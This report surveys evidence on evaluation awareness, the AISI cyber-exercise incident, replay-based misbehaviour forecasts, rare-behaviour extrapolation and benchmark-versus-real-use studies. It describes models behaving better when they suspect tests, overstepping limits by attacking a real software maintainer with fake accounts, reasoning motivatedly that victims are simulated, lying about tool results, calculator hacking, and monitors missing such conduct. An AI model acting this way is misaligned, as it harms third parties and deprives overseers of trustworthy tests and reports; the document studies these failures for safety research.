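Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested for alignment. Causal tests showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that unawareness made them more common, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

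Williams and colleagues have weaker evidence in the same direction. Their monitors judged that awareness and metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. This evidence relies on the monitors' assessments of transcripts rather than on an experiment that changed the model's awareness and measured the effect.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this in six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. It compares each model's activity on real user conversations with its activity on benchmark questions, and extracts a direction that separates the two. Adding or subtracting this direction while the model runs is meant to raise or lower its awareness of being tested. But real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject,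 so the intervention may change more than that awareness.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is hard to separate from its other traits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) shows that fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, also raised their evaluation awareness. In GPT-OSS-20b, steering with sycophancy-related features raised awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related ones. High awareness is therefore not good evidence that a model intends to deceive its testers. These experiments measure what changes awareness, but a safety bound depends on how awareness affects behaviour.

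### The AISI incident and its replay

An accident in July 2026 led to a more direct experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

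In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, which implied that it considered the model safe enough to release. The incident is only indirect evidence about that claim because the safeguards were off.

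During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" belonging to the exercise. If this false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical study (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested this by replaying the run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's commands. On long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers edited this summary. They first made its wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was live. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for up to 50 turns per run.

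In this experiment, clarifying who was real changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but had no detectable effect on whether it continued the attack. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

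Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a safety test made of questions would have given Mythos 5 a good score in a situation where it attacked every time. The outcome measure would have failed in that case whether or not the model recognised a test.

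The study also casts doubt on whether a model's stated beliefs explain its conduct. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although another model that reviewed the new evidence found that it pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs. Mythos 5's reasons were often invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, a statement that "this is a simulation" can be a product of the attack as well as a cause of it, and the simple mixture of a and b no longer describes the model's behaviour.

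The replay was itself a simulation, so it can't fully show what a model would do if it were certain that its target was real. In 9% of the replayed runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the responses to its commands were simulated. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main comparison because it so often suspected that the responses were simulated.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a defined target, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They read the models' reasoning to find out why some had stopped before doing so.

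| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
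| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it named alignment testing as a purpose of the exercise 45% of the time. The improvement could therefore come from better training, greater suspicion, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

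The newer models mostly cited scope and harm as their reasons for stopping, which fits the view that training has improved them. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the replays manually, they found that models which suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. They conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to lower the newer models' suspicion and count the attacks again.

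Opus 5.5 had a clean record over 300 runs, which were three repetitions of each of 100 exercises. The 95% upper bound would be 1% if all the runs were independent, and 3% if repetitions always turned out alike. If the model recognised 80% of the runs as alignment tests, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The bound on b would then be about 5%, even if those 60 were independent.

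Recognising a test can't explain every difference between test results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replay of the incident but almost never completed one in the broader set of exercises, although both settings were simulated. The difference probably arose because the models took over an attack already under way in the replay, whereas in the broader exercises they started from a summary of failed attempts and had to choose the attack themselves. Whether these test conditions are representative depends partly on how common each starting point is in real use.

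### When a model mistakes reality for a simulation

A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it thinks its victims are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the broader runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

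A developer can't dismiss such failures, because models also make this mistake in real surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. It believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

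Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, a safety document published with the model. In 0.76% of traffic from work inside the company, the model showed signs of believing that it was in a simulation. That share is large compared with a failure-rate bound of 0.1%. If a model caused harm in 10% of the tasks that it mistook for simulations, those tasks alone would add 0.076 percentage points to its failure rate.

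Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test. Counts of failures after release can also be inaccurate, because an automatic monitor may accept the model's false account of its situation. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four incidents for this reason.

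### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can try to remove the cues that reveal a test, but some are easy to overlook. In an experiment listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed-off computing environment and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

Developers can also take real conversations and have the new model write the next reply. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. In traditional alignment tests, stated awareness was 67 to 1,489 times as common as in real use. If t is close to u, the formula gives a small error whatever a and b are, so the developer doesn't have to know how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI has used such replays to forecast how often its models will misbehave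 after release. Replays cover the situations that users already bring to a chatbot, but to study rare and dangerous ones, such as an agent with a chance to attack a stranger's software, developers still have to construct scenarios that a model may recognise.

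## Forecasts from replayed conversations checked after release

OpenAI has had new models answer users' earlier ChatGPT conversations before release, to forecast how often the models would misbehave in use. The forecasts can be compared with real traffic after release, which tests nearly all the assumptions behind a simulation bound at once. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, which is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare. But most forecasts for the main test case were too low, one by a factor of 21, so they would have made poor upper limits.

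### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
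4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. A grading model applies them, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts cover the last three. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and 9 concern misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

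Because the openings come from real traffic, they include ordinary situations at roughly their real frequencies, and models identify replays as tests about as rarely as they do real conversations. The remaining risks are that users change what they ask, that the replay environment differs from the real one, and that the grader is wrong.

OpenAI made point forecasts, with no upper limit or confidence level. The researchers computed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released, to see how the method would have done. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The main results use the April forecasts, which were registered after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

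### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to reach here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published figures for that release give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

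The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
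| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also compared the replays with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which cover nine categories of disallowed content and use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the observed rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). The predictions differed in five cases, and those from the replays were correct in all five. Three of these cases concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so that test couldn't show a change. Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes at least this large.

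The replay forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the last release's rates would continue. For GPT-5.4, they were better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much. Still, assuming no change can never warn a developer that a model has become worse, whereas the replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

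The statistical evidence for the replays depends on the version of the forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly outperform either alternative. The April forecasts significantly outperformed those based on difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error in their difficult-prompt estimates, and correcting it weakened that result to p = 0.047. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

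#### If the forecasts had been bounds

Suppose OpenAI had published each GPT-5.4 forecast as a 95% simulation bound, calculated with the exact binomial formula as if the forecast came from 200,000 independent replays, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. About one bound in 20 should fail by chance alone. The observed rate would have exceeded the bound in nine of the 20 categories, though only narrowly in two. For calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, which gives a bound of 3.9 per 100,000. The observed rate was nine times higher.

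A 50% error in a forecast may not matter to a developer who wants to know roughly how common a problem is. But with 200,000 replays, a bound that allows only for sampling error is likely to be too narrow to cover an error that large.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic during the study. Their automated audit later found it in replays of GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed it before release.

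The forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. It implied that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its rate under GPT-5.2, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic after release. This is close to a paired trial, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same in both settings. Any difference between these replays and the real replies, beyond sampling noise, comes from the replay environment. The difference between replays on GPT-5.4's openings and replays on GPT-5.2's comes from the change in traffic. The two errors multiply:

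forecast / observed rate = (error from changed traffic) × (error from the environment)

They can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The assumption that the environment was faithful therefore failed. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

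Traffic and behaviour also drift between releases. In the typical category, the weekly misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Part of this may reflect OpenAI's updates to its models' standing instructions, which would also make the deployed system different from the one tested. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Their check of GPT-5.4 covered just the second and third weeks after release, so it doesn't show how long a forecast remains accurate.

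#### Later forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the model's safety tests. To reduce the effect of errors in the replay environment, OpenAI compares a replay of the new model with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic. If the environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour for both models, the ratio between their rates is still right. The errors don't cancel if the new model uses a tool in a way the old one didn't.

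The replays predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once, so at its 10% significance level, about one unchanged category in ten would appear to change by chance. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

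OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the replay software so much afterwards that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with real traffic. A developer that keeps improving its simulator can lose the ability to check past predictions this way unless it also keeps the old measurement procedure running.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

Replays are hardest when a model works as an agent. One coding task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

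Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the response to each command. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model:

- the record of the original task;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past commands and their responses;
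- read-only access to network services.

The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the misbehaviour rates were also similar to those in real use.

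This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulation over eight rounds against a judge built on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice other flaws. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model departs from the old model's path. New kinds of misbehaviour may well begin with such a departure, so the simulation may be least reliable for the cases developers most need it to predict.

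### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When they used the WildChat replays to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

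In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to work with tools, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, so the conditions were unrepresentative in the area where use of the models had changed most. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

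Replayed conversations could reveal a fault even when neither of the models in the original chats was known for it. On WildChat, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, so an outside auditor could have found the problem without access to private data.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain, roughly tripled.

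### What a shared grader can hide

A valid outcome measure is the one assumption this comparison doesn't test, because the same grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. A close match shows that the grader flags replies about as often in both settings, but not that it flags the right ones. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both the replays and real traffic, the forecast will still look accurate.

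False alarms also matter when the true rates are this low. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. That adds about 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the observed rate, which is more than the observed rate in five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Adding the same amount to both rates also brings their ratio closer to 1, so the forecast looks more accurate. If the true rate rose from 1 per 100,000 at the time of the forecast to 5 after release, the measured rates would be about 11 and 15, and the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.4 instead of 5.

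OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports but notes that their labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues add that detecting strategic deception often requires a model's reasoning to reveal its intent, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

### Failures too rare for a replay

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. From this they derived a statistical limit of one in 35,000 replies on how often any new kind occurs. A kind that occurs at that rate would turn up about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and the chance of it turning up fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. If there are at most ten such kinds, the chance that any of them turns up fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. The limit holds only if the audit catches every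 kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times. The evidence for that is thin, since the only success is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking.

Replays will usually miss rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. Over a billion conversations, the same failure would happen about 100 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of the published experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

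Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, compares a method of this kind with extrapolation from a model's internal activity, in a simple setting where the rare event is a single fragment of text. Neither approach helps if the failure depends on a new capability that old conversations never trigger.

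### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's replies usually vary randomly, so the same query may get both safe and dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single pass or failure. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger deployment will be.

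The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and makes differences between small probabilities easier to see. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

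For example, a developer might test 1,000 queries and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here goes through these two points instead of ten. Between them, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the trend stays linear, each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again.

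| Riskiest share of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query should therefore trigger the behaviour about 2% of the time. If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

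Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the chance that at least one gets a bad reply is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this combined risk and the risk of the worst query.

#### How well the extrapolation worked

The main experiments used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast the result of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these forecasts, they calculated the probability that the model being tested would produce one particular sentence containing the information.

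Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000 queries. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Such misses are easier because the probability of one exact sentence can be extremely small. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

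The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast used as an upper limit on the worst query's risk would therefore have held only about two thirds of the time. A developer who wanted 95% confidence would need to add a margin to the forecast, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained a key term from the answer. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The method also gave fairly accurate forecasts of models choosing power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under ordinary instructions such as "act as a health assistant". These choices may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

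#### The assumption about the tail

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight at high scores. They base this on an analogy between searching more queries for the worst one and training a model for longer, which lowers its prediction error in a regular way. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and a test of 1,000 queries may not reach scores high enough for the line to be straight.

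A hidden group of dangerous queries would make the forecast too low. If one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model comply, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect the risk. A deployment of 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If it did, the model would be certain to comply with the worst query, compared with a forecast probability of 2%.

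The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not check this assumption against real users. Their "deployments" were further queries from the same generator, at most 1,000 times as many as in the test. Real attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage and continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can update the forecast as traffic changes and stop the deployment before the risk becomes too high.

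## Benchmark scores compared with results from real users and real work

OpenAI's forecasts could not show whether its grader was right. Other researchers have tested outcome measures more directly, by using real people in place of a benchmark's automatic scoring or simulated users. In most of these studies, language models did worse than their benchmark results implied, though some benchmarks understated their performance. The studies tested what benchmark scores imply, not published bounds. For example, a high score on a medical exam suggests that a chatbot is fit to advise patients, and a high score on a coding test suggests that its code is fit to use.

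### Medical advice

The largest gap appeared in a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

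Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also ran two tests without human participants. In one, each model received the full scenario and answered the questions itself, 60 times per scenario. In the other, a language model played the patient and consulted the chatbot in a total of 300 conversations.

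| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% (± 1.0) | 56.3% (± 2.3) |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% (± 5.5) | 57.3% (± 5.6) |
| Real person with a model | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |

The margins of error are for 95% confidence. Those for the models alone are calculated from the 1,800 responses, and those for real people are about 4 points, with 600 responses per group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used a chatbot (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The two did not differ significantly in their choice of care.

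Llama 3 on its own failed to name a relevant condition in about five of 600 responses. If those responses were independent, the exact binomial formula would give a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on its failure rate. People who used Llama 3 failed to do so at least 65% of the time, nearly 40 times the bound. A hundred times as many responses would have lowered the bound to about 0.9%, making it even more misleading about how often users fail.

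Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

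The rest of the loss came after the model replied, when users had to decide which suggestions to believe. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. On users' final lists, 39% of the conditions were correct, so users were hardly better than the models at picking out the right ones.

Testing the models alone therefore violated two assumptions. The test conditions were not representative, because doctors had written a complete description of each case. The outcome measure was not valid, because it scored the model's answer instead of the decision a patient would make after reading it.

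#### Simulated patients

Simulated patients are meant to fix both problems at little cost, since they have to describe the symptoms and then make the decision. In this trial they reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing care, where they did about as well as the models alone. One likely reason they differed from real patients is that a language model can repeat the details of a scenario accurately, while people forget some and don't know which ones matter.

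The simulated patients also varied too little. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The 5.6-point margin in the table was calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent, which is reasonable for estimating how simulated patients do on these ten scenarios. For estimating how they would do on other medical problems, the margin is about 18 points, because conversations within a combination nearly always agree and the 300 together give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. Even 18 points is too narrow, since the three models faced the same ten scenarios.

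A poor simulator can still be useful if its results rise and fall with the real ones. Bean and colleagues checked whether real people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people did too. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for two of the models and −0.17 for the third, all indistinguishable from zero, so using these simulated patients would have saved practically no real trials. For choosing care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, a weak relationship that may still help a little.

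Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with the models. The researchers selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with those of people using the same models. The models' exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

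This trial also has limits. The participants were not ill, so they may have taken less care or thought more clearly than frightened patients would. All three models date from 2024, and current ones might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues write that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether users will benefit. The trial is stronger evidence against the testing method than against today's chatbots, because a test that could not detect this failure in 2024 would not show whether a later model still had it.

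### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and automated tests check whether the patch works. In practice, a maintainer also has to accept the patch before it becomes part of the software.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The patches covered 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. To allow for changes in taste and inconsistent reviewing, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates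 by 0.68.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (95% interval about 19 to 29). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points (interval about 31 to 39). METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

The adjusted interval is too narrow because METR treats the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as exact. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 81%. The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 15 points if the true rate for human patches were 53% and grow to about 30 points if it were 81%, so a gap remains across this range.

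Test results were an unreliable outcome measure because maintainers rejected some patches that passed. Whether this matters for safety depends on their reasons. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, which harms nobody directly. Others did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the software, and a bound on faulty code should count both of these failures. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

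Since each patch has both a test result and a maintainer's verdict, the study resembles a set of paired trials. The error in test scores varies too much between models for a developer to correct the next model's score by subtracting 24 points. METR also found only weak evidence about how the gap is changing. Acceptance rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and was smaller when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

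METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

### How long developers take with AI

A model can write usable code without saving its user any time. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified unaided, which had seemed to imply that they would speed up the work.

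In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results of both together:

| | Early 2025 | From August 2025, returning developers | From August 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

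METR thinks that developers probably got faster, but it calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much. Both of the later intervals include zero, and the trial had lost some of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the table alone doesn't show that better models turned a slowdown into a speed-up.

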